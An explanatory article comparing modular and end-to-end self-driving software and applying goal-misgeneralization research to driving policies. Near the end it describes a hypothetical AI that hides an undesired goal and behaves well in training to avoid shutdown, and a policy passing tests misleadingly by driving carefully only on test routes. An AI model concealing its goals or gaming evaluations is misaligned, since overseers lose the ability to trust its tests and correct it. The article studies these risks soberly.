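# Modular and end-to-end self-driving systems and the risk of misaligned goals

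## How do a modular driving stack and an end-to-end driving policy differ?

Software in a self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras and, in many designs, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers classify these systems by how much work is left to a human, on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the software drives while a person constantly watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the person may stop driving but must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within set conditions, such as one city, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

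For most of the field's history, developers built modular stacks, which split driving into perception, prediction, planning and control, with each part built separately. The planner, which chooses the path, usually followed rules or formulas that engineers had written. In recent years, several companies have instead trained one system to turn sensor data into driving, largely by training it to imitate human drivers. Researchers call this system an end-to-end policy. In machine learning, a policy is anything that maps situations to actions.

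The difference matters for AI alignment, the study of whether an AI system pursues what its designers intend. In a modular stack, engineers specify the car's objectives, well or badly, and anyone with access to the code can look them up. An end-to-end policy contains no such written objectives, and it acquires whatever tendencies its driving has by training on recordings.

### The van in a modular stack

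A delivery van is double-parked on a two-way street, blocking the lane. The car behind it must cross the centre line to get past. An oncoming car is 70 metres beyond the van, and the road behind that car is empty.

Perception comes first and turns the raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, outline, position and speed, such as a stationary van 15 metres ahead or a car approaching at 10 metres per second. A localization module places the vehicle on a detailed map. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the design guide of an open-source driving project, calls the combined output the "local world representation". The planner receives this instead of the camera images.

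The prediction module estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It predicts that the oncoming car will reach the van in about seven seconds. The van's movement is harder to predict because the sensor data fit two possibilities. The van may be parked and stay put, or it may be the last vehicle in a queue and roll forward at any moment.

The planner then generates candidate trajectories, meaning paths with a speed at every point: stay behind the van, pull out at once, or let the oncoming car go by and then pull out. A cost function gives each candidate a score, and the planner picks the lowest. In a simple form, with τ for a trajectory and w₁ to w₄ for weights that engineers choose:

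    C(τ) = w₁ · collision risk
         + w₂ · seconds in the oncoming lane
         + w₃ · seconds of delay
         + w₄ · harshness of steering and braking

    chosen trajectory τ* = the τ with the smallest C(τ)

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can change the car's decision. Suppose that the oncoming car has gone by, so that collision risk is close to zero, and that the manoeuvre is gentle. The planner looks eight seconds ahead and assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of delay and 4 to each second in the oncoming lane. Staying behind the van has a total penalty of 8. Passing takes three seconds in the oncoming lane and one second of delay, for a total of 13, so the car stays where it is, and it will stay at every later calculation until the van leaves. If an engineer lowers the oncoming-lane penalty from 4 to 2, the total for passing falls to 7 and the car passes,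 even though the street is the same.

Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects small deviations. The whole chain repeats many times a second.

An engineer reviewing a bad pass can inspect every handover in this chain to see whether the van was on the object list, whether the prediction had it moving, and which candidate won and by how much. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, credit the modular design with this ease of inspection and debugging, but they also describe its drawbacks. Developers tune an object detector for mean average precision, a score for finding and locating objects, and tune the planner for safety and comfort, so the parts do not share one target. Errors compound from stage to stage. Information is also lost at the interfaces. If the object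 list has no field for open rear doors or for a courier carrying parcels, the planner cannot use either, even if the cameras recorded them clearly.

### Who writes the objective

A modular stack can include learned modules as well as hand-written rules. Autoware calls the default stack in its current release rule-based, but many of its perception modules, including the lidar object detectors, are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training. The release also includes an optional planner that has learned from data to propose trajectories, using the tracked objects, map and traffic-light states supplied by the ordinary modules. A stack can therefore keep every interface and still have no hand-written planner.

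Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, has more reason than most to draw a sharp contrast between modular and end-to-end systems. Yet he acknowledged in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that any competent developer now uses deep learning in parts of the stack. He said the older modular systems differ in that they keep hand-built interfaces, depend on high-definition maps and perhaps rely on more hardware.

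The two approaches therefore differ little on perception. They differ mainly in who writes the planner's objective, and some systems fall in between. Chen and colleagues describe systems that still sample trajectories and score each one, but learn the cost function from human driving. Training pushes the cost of the trajectory the human took below the cost of the alternatives by a margin. In the van example, training would set the cost of the oncoming lane so that the human's choice had the lowest cost, instead of an engineer setting it at 4 or 2. Engineers can still print and inspect the learned costs.

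### The van in an end-to-end policy

An end-to-end policy takes in camera frames of the same street, together with the car's speed and route, and outputs a planned path or steering and acceleration. The network's layers compute numerical features along the way, none of which has to correspond to "van" or "oncoming lane". Chen and colleagues define such systems as "fully differentiable programs" that turn raw sensor data into a plan or control actions. "Differentiable" means that developers can calculate how a small change in any internal number would alter the final output. They can therefore use an error in the driving to calculate a correction for every part of the system, including the layers that first process the image.

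The basic training method is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is short:

    minimise over θ:   E [ ℓ( π_θ(s), a ) ]   for pairs (s, a) from the recordings

Here s is a recorded situation, a is what the human driver did in it, π is the policy, and θ is all of the policy's adjustable numbers. The function ℓ measures the distance between the policy's output and the human's action, and E is the average over the recordings. Training adjusts θ to bring the policy's output as close as possible, on average, to what the human did.

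For the van, the recordings might hold thousands of similar scenes in which drivers slowed, waited for a gap and steered around. Where the untrained policy would have driven straight on, its output differs greatly from the recording, and training adjusts θ to reduce the difference. The choice of ℓ also affects what the policy learns. Suppose that half the drivers stayed behind the van and half moved out by two metres. If ℓ is squared distance and the policy outputs a single number, the output that minimises the average ℓ is the mean, one metre, and that path clips the corner of the van. Developers can avoid this by using outputs that represent several separate options. Autoware's learned planner, for example, produces a set of candidate trajectories.

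The loss has no term for collisions, for the oncoming lane or for delay. The policy learns to pass carefully only because the people in the recordings mostly did. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, since nobody has to design a reward by hand. It also means that how well the policy drives depends on the quality of the recordings, whereas in the modular stack it depended on the weights.

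Chen and colleagues trace end-to-end driving to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a small network steered using input from a camera and a laser range finder. Networks now handle much more input. Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, that thirty seconds of video from a car's seven or eight cameras, with the other inputs, can come to about two billion tokens, the small units into which a network divides its input. The network must reduce them to roughly two, the next steering and acceleration values.

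### Designs in between

"End-to-end" describes how developers train a system and doesn't specify how they divide it up. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes an interview in which Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that developers can keep modules and still let the error signal run through all of them. Few current systems are purely a network or purely a set of rules, though much of the public argument contrasts the two.

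The monolith, at one end of the range, is a single network with no separate perception or planning. Autoware's guide describes such a network as having no traffic-light or lane detection; it represents these things implicitly or not at all. Some monoliths are vision-language-action models, which build on a model trained on images and text and can output a written explanation along with the trajectory.

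Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, has proposed a design that keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together. Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of its mobility division, presented the design at a Vienna conference, as Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*. If such a car handles the van badly, the training correction passes through planning into perception and also changes the interface between them. Engineers may then no longer be able to read that interface. An audience member asked Pillin how interpretable it was, and Yoshida reports that he had no good answer or had not understood the question. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, told Yoshida that developers need a data structure in the middle that lets people "wiretap" the process.

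Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the company's system as roughly this kind of compromise. The parts exchange learned features and train jointly, but the system also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder combines their outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A separate onboard validation layer checks those trajectories.

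Autoware's guide places that last idea, a learned driver with separate checks, at the end of its roadmap. A learned model proposes a trajectory, dedicated safety perception (which may use lidar and radar, or plain rules) detects obstacles independently, and a "safety guardian" compares the trajectory with those obstacles. On the street with the van, the learned model might pull out because low sun hides the oncoming car from the cameras, and the guardian would stop the manoeuvre based on the radar data.

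Kendall says that attempts to combine a rules-based stack with a learned one often get the worst of both or merely add cost and complexity. By contrast, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a monolith makes it easy to start but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Both men are defending their companies' products. Understanding AI says both camps probably exaggerate their differences, citing a Wayve diagram that shows a "safety expert sub-system" next to the main network. Wayve has published little about how that component works.

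### The reasons developers give

Most accounts of the difference start with the interfaces between modules. Elluswamy called the one between perception and planning ill-defined and lossy, and said that carrying uncertainty across it is very hard. If perception is 70 per cent sure that the van is parked, for example, a list entry reading "parked" discards the 30 per cent chance that it is not, while an entry that keeps both possibilities forces every later module to handle them. Speaking from the hybrid side, Dolgov made the same complaint, saying that nobody can list a set of variables that is sufficient for good driving. People also have to write the code that connects the modules. Elluswamy added that one network takes a predictable time to run, whereas branching code can cause irregular delays.

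Tesla's second argument is that some driving behaviour is hard to code. Elluswamy showed a car that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. An explicit cost function would need penalties for driving through water and for using the wrong side of the road, and both would have to work on every street. He described the general problem as one of codifying human values. His example is good evidence that such penalties are hard to write, but it does not establish that a network trained on human driving learns better ones, since a clip of one sensible manoeuvre leaves out the cases in which the same policy crossed the line when it should have waited.

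The two designs also differ in how they improve with data. Chen and colleagues say that an end-to-end system has the potential to improve simply as developers add training resources, without anyone rewriting the planner for each new situation. According to Autoware's guide, a learned planner can also be expected to pick up local habits, since people drive differently in London and in Mumbai. Kendall's favourite evidence comes from Tokyo, where Wayve gave journalists rides in a Nissan four months after it first drove in the city and first had that vehicle. This was a company demonstration on a date the company chose, so it is better evidence of quick adaptation than of safety.

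Koopman told Yoshida that end-to-end training lets a company employ fewer programmers and no staff to label objects, and that it takes much less work to get the first 90 per cent of driving right. He called it seductive for that reason, and dangerous for safety. Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden, a national research centre, said the move to end-to-end training turns the coordination of subsystems into a data problem, which works "given enough data". Elluswamy acknowledges that Tesla used the modular approach because it was much easier to debug.

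### Tesla and Wayve

According to passages from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk that Greenspun (2023) reproduces, Tesla's software, before the move to end-to-end driving, applied rules such as stopping at a red light, keeping to the middle of the lane and not crossing a double yellow line. Engineers maintained these rules by hand in hundreds of thousands of lines of C++. The passages also describe an intermediate stage, when a learned planner worked alongside the rules. Shroff, a Tesla engineer, explains that the car no longer finds its path from rules only but "by also relying on a neural network" that has learned from millions of human examples.

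Tesla said that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software removed the rules. The usual figure for the deleted code comes from Musk's own statement during a live-streamed test drive in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that he said version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 "basically none of that". He was talking about the explicit control code, such as the part that told the car what a roundabout is. Isaacson's figure of "hundreds of thousands" is similar in size.

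Customers received the new software in stages. The release notes, quoted in *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI* (Jackson Chen), described it as "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", but *Tesla rolls out FSD v12 beta* (Sanchez) notes that the change covered only city streets. Highway driving still used the older hand-written commands until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025), so for much of that year a single Tesla switched between the two kinds of planner depending on the road. This also makes some comparisons unreliable. Fortune pointed out that figures for version 12.5 mix highway miles from before and after the highway update, and that the progress Musk had praised as exponential looks much more linear without the older builds.

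Wayve never had such a stack to replace. Kendall says the company was already criticizing the practice of splitting driving into hand-engineered components when it pitched to its first investors in 2017, and that for years people in the industry told him the alternative was unsafe and impossible to interpret. Wayve trains one network on data from many vehicles, countries and sensor sets, some with only cameras and some with radar and lidar, and sells it to carmakers. It doesn't use high-definition maps. Wayve also trains world models, networks that simulate how a scene will develop. Kendall credits them with behaviour that nobody coded, such as edging forward at a junction where the view is blocked until the car can see. He accepts that more data alone will not remove every error and says the architecture has to be safe by design.

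On 3 September 2026, Wayve (2026) announced its first public ride service, which offers trips through Uber in London in electric Ford Mustangs, each with a trained supervisor behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reported that the two companies had safety authorisation for 15 vehicles and could not give a date for driverless trips. It also reported that an operator had briefly taken control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration two days earlier. The supervisor is both a precaution and a legal requirement. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars run under private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that Wayve and Uber have not used the permit route for driverless services that Britain opened in May.

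One early complaint from London closely resembles the scene with the van. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London* relays an account from the magazine Autocar in which a Wayve car in Whitehall stopped behind a car parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. This is a single user's report, and "mistaking it for a queue" is an observer's interpretation of why the car stopped. In a modular stack, an engineer could check that interpretation against the prediction module's output for the parked car. With a single network, the engineer needs other tools to distinguish a misjudged queue from, say, a learned reluctance to cross the centre line.

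### What the companies say they run

Nobody outside these companies can inspect the software, so even specialists have had to guess how it is built. In autumn 2025 Koopman told Yoshida that he had heard speculation about Waymo going end-to-end and had "no idea" whether it was true. Waymo published its description of a jointly trained system a few months later. Marketing also affects how companies describe these systems. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which Elluswamy said most competitors use a modular design, with separate perception, planning and control. That does not fit Waymo's own account well.

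Supervision is easier to check, because passengers can see whether anyone sits at the wheel. The FSD software in Tesla customers' cars is a Level 2 system that a driver must watch, but the company's robotaxis carried passengers with no safety staff aboard in seven US cities by early November 2026, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 19 November, Tesla extended rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, from Austin to Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla and Waymo now have fleets of similar size in Texas. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) lists 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on the state's register for driverless operation, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying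 riders.

Waymo, which says it has driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, suspended freeway trips across the United States in the same month. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that California had barred it from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. In London, Wayve's cars still had a safety driver in the front seat that autumn, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Nvidia, the chip maker, supplies a driving model that others can build into a vehicle.

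| Company | Design, as described by the source named | Human supervision, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One end-to-end network from camera video to driving actions, in Elluswamy's account | Driver must watch at all times in customers' cars; no staff aboard robotaxis in the seven cities that IT之家 lists |
| Wayve | One end-to-end network, in Kendall's account to Sequoia Capital; a "safety expert sub-system" also appears in the company diagram that Understanding AI discusses | Safety driver in the front seat on London rides, as Eastern Eye reports |
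| Waymo | Jointly trained components with readable intermediate outputs and a separate validation layer, in Waymo's account | No human driver in its US robotaxis; freeway trips suspended in November, as Asianet Newsable reports |
| Nvidia | Alpamayo 1.5, a reasoning model that outputs a trajectory and a written explanation, in Autoware's description | Depends on the vehicle that carries the model |

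## What would count as a driving system having the wrong goal?

Researchers distinguish three faults that could make a self-driving car run a red light at night. In a capability failure, the camera fails to pick out the lamp. In misspecification, the developers trained the car on a score that ignored red lights. In goal misgeneralization, the training was sound but still produced a policy that brakes for something other than the light. The violation looks the same from outside in each case, but a better camera would help only if the car had missed the lamp.

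### Three kinds of failure

In a capability failure, the system cannot perceive, predict or act well enough to do the job. For example, rain on the lens hides a traffic light, or the car brakes too late. Such a failure is not evidence that the car was pursuing a different goal.

Misspecification is a fault in the objective, where the formula or training signal rewards something other than what its designers wanted. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on training driving policies beyond human demonstrations, contains an example. The researchers added a reward for obeying red lights to a policy that already received the state of each light. Its violation rate, measured only in scenes where the recorded human had obeyed, fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent. All six of the policy's overall scores on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners, also fell. The nuPlan score does not count traffic-light violations,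 so a developer who chose software by that score alone would pick the version that runs more red lights.

The recordings used to train a cloned policy act as its specification. If the recorded drivers rolled through stop signs and the policy does the same, it has matched a training signal that was wrong.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training signal is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish what designers wish for, the blueprint they train on, and the resulting behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the wish and the blueprint, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the blueprint and the behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both.

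Without access to the training data, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a flaw in the training feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps the ratings rarely covered harmful requests, and the model generalized "be informative" to them. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers. In that case, the model learned the behavior that the raters favored, and the example is not goal misgeneralization.

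### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

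To make "appears to optimize" precise, they borrow a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer records the system's path τ and compares two kinds of explanation for it. The system could be a device, meaning a fixed set of reactions such as "wall ahead, turn left", or an agent that pursues some reward R.

    p_agt(τ) = Σ_R  η(R) · p(τ | R)      summed over possible rewards R
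    p_dev(τ) = Σ_d  η(d) · p(τ | d)      summed over possible devices d

    goal misgeneralization:  reward in the new environment is low, and
                             p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average

Here η is the weight the observer gives to each reward or device beforehand. Langosco and colleagues tried the method on paths across a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led straight to the square where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. The method works well on a grid, but a city street is a large, complex environment, and the researchers say the method quickly becomes impossible to compute in such environments.

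Shah and colleagues' definition does not require a reward, so it also covers policies trained by behavioural cloning. A system meets the definition if, in the new setting, it still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour does not fit that goal and does fit some other goal. They provisionally say that a system has a capability if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training it from scratch.

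Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, steering neatly around obstacles while collecting penalties, and scored far below a policy that moved at random. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information to tell that something was wrong. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure.

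The definitions can lead to different conclusions about a car that cannot make out a traffic light in the dark and drives smoothly through the junction. The car acts purposefully and does badly, which could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the car could not have obeyed a light it could not see. Their stricter definition suits driving better, since poor visibility so often explains errors on the road.

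### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The reward was correct, but in these levels an agent trying to go right would earn the same points as one trying to get the coin.

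They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may still have influenced it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent scored almost the same with the coin invisible. They concluded that it picked up coins only when it happened to run into them.

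"Go right" is a guess about what the agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The system had therefore learned two proxies. A proxy is something that is correlated with the intended goal in training but may not be later.

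In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Other tasks needed larger changes to training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner until they had spread the cheese over quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that randomizing the training environments, a standard method, still led to goal misgeneralization in grid worlds. Training that minimized the worst shortfall from the best achievable score was more robust.

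Researchers also cannot easily predict which proxy a network will learn. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape tended to have more influence than colour.

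### A red light at an empty junction

Suppose developers train a policy to imitate daytime recordings from a busy city, where there are always other cars at the lights. Two rules would fit all the recordings.

| Situation | "Stop when the light is red" | "Stop when the cars around me stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, other cars stop (in the recordings) | Stops | Stops |
| Green light, other cars move (in the recordings) | Drives | Drives |
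| Red light, no other cars | Stops | Drives through |
| Red light, the car ahead drives on | Stops | Drives through |
| Green light, cars in the next lane are stuck | Drives | Stops |

Both rules match the human drivers equally well, so the training loss does not distinguish between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and argues that training under it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. *ReCCoVER* (2022) shows the difference in a toy traffic grid, using one policy that relied entirely on the vehicle in front and another that relied on the light. When the vehicle in front drove through a red light, the first policy followed it and the second stopped.

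Real recordings include some drivers waiting alone at a red light, and the CoinRun result suggests that a few such clips might be enough to teach a planner to follow the light rather than the traffic. But developers can also build the coincidence between green lights and moving traffic into their data. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the recordings behind nuPlan, reports that the dataset's developers inferred a green light from vehicles moving through the part of the junction that the light controls. This method recovered 5.2 times as many light states as YOLOv3, an image detector that classified only 66.4 per cent of the visible lights correctly. However, a planner trained on these labels receives light states that were inferred from the movement of traffic.

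If the car runs the red light at the empty junction, it may have learned the wrong rule, or it may have learned the right rule but be unable to see the light. Adding other cars doesn't settle which. If the car now stops when they stop, it may be following the traffic, or it may be using the traffic as evidence about a light it cannot see, which would be sensible. *Agent-aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) proposes a traffic-light classifier that relies partly on the movements of other cars, on the assumption that their drivers mostly obey the law.

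Engineers can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the network registered "red" while the car drove on. A hybrid stack may report the state of the light as one of its readable outputs. With a single network, an engineer can compare its internal features at that moment with those it produces at other red lights. If they match, and the car crosses smoothly and slows for a cyclist on the way, then the system detected the red light and could still drive competently, so the fault lies in the rule.

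Shah and colleagues' definition suggests a second check, which is useful because a network may encode the light in features that have no effect on its driving. Engineers could briefly tune the policy on a few clips of cars waiting alone at night, then test it at junctions it has never seen. If the policy soon stops reliably, it already had most of the capability it needed. If it needs about as much training as a new network, the original fault was a capability failure.

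The same kind of check can also provide evidence that a policy does not have the wrong goal. Cloned policies sometimes stay stopped after a light turns green. Researchers often attribute this to causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it (the subject of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019)). *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) examined a network's features during such stops in a simulator. Red traffic lights made up 56 per cent of what the features indicated, and vehicles in the way only 3 per cent, so many of the stops may have happened because the network misread the light.

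### Does a copy of human driving have a goal?

One objection is that a cloned policy only maps situations to actions, so it has no goal and cannot have a wrong one.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) supports the objection by defining an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently had they known what the heater would do. The paper makes much the same point about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights are frozen.

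With a cloned driver, the adapting happens even further back in the process, when the human drivers it learns from change how they drive. If every car's brakes became weaker, human drivers would brake earlier, and so would a policy retrained on new recordings of them. The policy already installed in the car would brake as before.

Shah and colleagues define a goal by how behaviour generalizes, without requiring the system to represent the goal internally or to have any desire. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent when that helps predict it. Orseau and colleagues give examples of when it does. Physics predicts a falling stone better than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally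 simple descriptions. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is entirely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a great deal, while a list of the network's weights would be long and uninformative. A network can therefore be a mapping from inputs to actions and still be easiest to predict by treating it as having a goal.

A drawback of this reply is that, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains, the intentional stance leaves no observer-independent truth about whether a system has a goal, only better and worse models of the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) therefore asks to what extent someone can see a system as optimizing a goal.

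Brown and Young supply some evidence for the reply. They put their agents in mazes with pairs of objects, where training had never rewarded choosing one object over the other. The agents still chose consistently enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two they would reach more often, with 89.73 per cent accuracy on pairs left out of the calculation. These agents had learned from reward, in small mazes where the whole task was to reach an object, so the result gives only indirect support for the claim that a policy cloned from human driving generalizes as coherently.

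The two views imply different kinds of error. If a cloned policy is only a mapping, its errors at unfamiliar junctions may be scattered, and the natural fix is to add more recordings of similar junctions. If it generalizes as though it followed a rule, its errors should form a pattern. For example, a policy that stops only when the cars around it stop would run a red light when alone, follow another car through one, and wait at a green light beside a stalled queue. An engineer who had seen one of these errors could predict the others and test for them in a simulator.

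The views also differ on whether better perception would help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with an accurate model of the world and a biased model of reward. Improving the model of the world could make matters worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a policy that follows the traffic would follow it more exactly if it tracked the surrounding cars better, but it would still run the red light when alone. Engineers can look for such patterns without agreeing whether to call the rule behind them a goal.

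### How serious could a wrong goal be?

The mildest problem is a misleading cue, where the policy reacts to the wrong thing in one kind of situation. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes one in a planner trained in the CARLA driving simulator to imitate a rule-based expert. The expert pulled out around an obstacle only when the road was clear, so the planner learned to use its own rotation as a sign that the road was clear. The researchers turned the simulated car by hand in four scenes with oncoming traffic. In all four, the planned speed jumped abruptly to that of normal driving when the rotation reached around 10 to 15 degrees.

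A stable wrong objective would be more serious, because it would affect many situations and the car would pursue it skillfully. Shah and colleagues' agent did worse than random movement because it was good at following its partner. A car whose overriding goal was to match the surrounding traffic might speed when others speed and fail to stop for a pedestrian whom the car ahead ignored.

The most serious possibility is a system that conceals its goal or resists correction. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pursues an undesired goal but can predict that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. During training, it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goal, so no score based on its outputs could distinguish the two.

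A driving policy can learn a misleading cue, as Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner did. In principle, it could also learn a stable wrong objective. This would require only a proxy that holds across many recordings, not long-range planning, and following the traffic is a plausible candidate. Fixed weights don't prevent this, because they preserve a wrong rule just as well as a right one.

Concealment would require much more. The policy would need to represent its developers and the fact that it is being tested, and it would have to choose its actions to influence whether the software is later changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner sets the car's speed from points that extend only two seconds ahead. Commercial planners may look further, but even a one-minute horizon would end long before the next software update. It would also be hard to deceive an engineer through steering and acceleration,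 and a policy whose weights stay fixed in use cannot learn from one trip that hiding something helps on the next.

These limits are weaker for some designs, such as vision-language-action models, which have broader knowledge and can produce text as well as driving actions. Developers also retrain policies on data from their fleets, so the combination of cars, data and training adapts over months even though each installed policy does not. A policy could also pass a test misleadingly without concealing anything. If its training recordings showed unusually careful driving on test routes, it might drive carefully there and less carefully elsewhere.

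Langosco, Shah, Gerstenecker and their colleagues do not report any car that concealed its aim or resisted correction. Gerstenecker's team looked for flaws in their planner and found shortcuts, memorized trajectories and collisions. But none of these researchers tested a production car for concealment, so their work cannot rule it out in cars on the road.

### What evidence would show a wrong goal

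To show that a driving system has misgeneralized its goal, researchers first need to show that it has kept its skill in the new situation. It should still hold its lane, control its speed and react to other road users. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner did not always keep its skill. When they placed it too close to an obstacle, it planned a path into it, which is a capability failure.

Showing that a driving system has the wrong goal also requires evidence that its aim has changed. Its behaviour should fit some other rule in several situations where that rule and the intended one call for different actions, and the training signal must not have rewarded the other rule over the intended one. The planner's reliance on its own rotation does not meet this standard, because it involves a single cue in one kind of manoeuvre.

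Finally, researchers have to rule out a perception failure. Gerstenecker and colleagues could largely rule this out because they gave their planner the true positions of the surrounding vehicles. For a policy that works from camera images, researchers would have to show that the network had detected the red light or pedestrian when the car failed to stop.

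## Were hand-written driving objectives free of alignment problems?

A planner that minimizes a hand-written formula has not learned a goal, so it has none to misgeneralize. The formula can still be wrong, however. Any choice of weights sets a trade-off between delay and danger, even if the engineer who chose them did not think of them that way.

### The price of a collision

Developers rarely publish the cost functions in their cars, so the numbers here are invented. A simple planner for city streets might combine four kinds of term:

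    C(τ) = 1000 · probability of a collision
         +    1 · seconds of delay
         +  0.5 · number of harsh braking or steering actions
         +    2 · number of traffic-rule violations

Suppose the car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. It can go now or wait five seconds for a larger gap, and both trajectories are smooth and legal. The penalty for waiting is 5, and the penalty for going now is 1,000 times the probability p of a collision. The planner goes whenever 1000p is less than 5, so it will run a collision risk of up to 1 in 200 to save five seconds. A car that took a 1 in 200 risk once a day would crash nearly twice a year on average.

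The same weights can produce a car that doesn't stop at stop signs. If a full stop takes three seconds and rolling through counts as one violation, rolling through gets a lower total penalty as long as it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 risk of collision. This behaviour doesn't require an instruction to ignore the sign. It follows from the weights for delay and violations, which may have looked reasonable separately.

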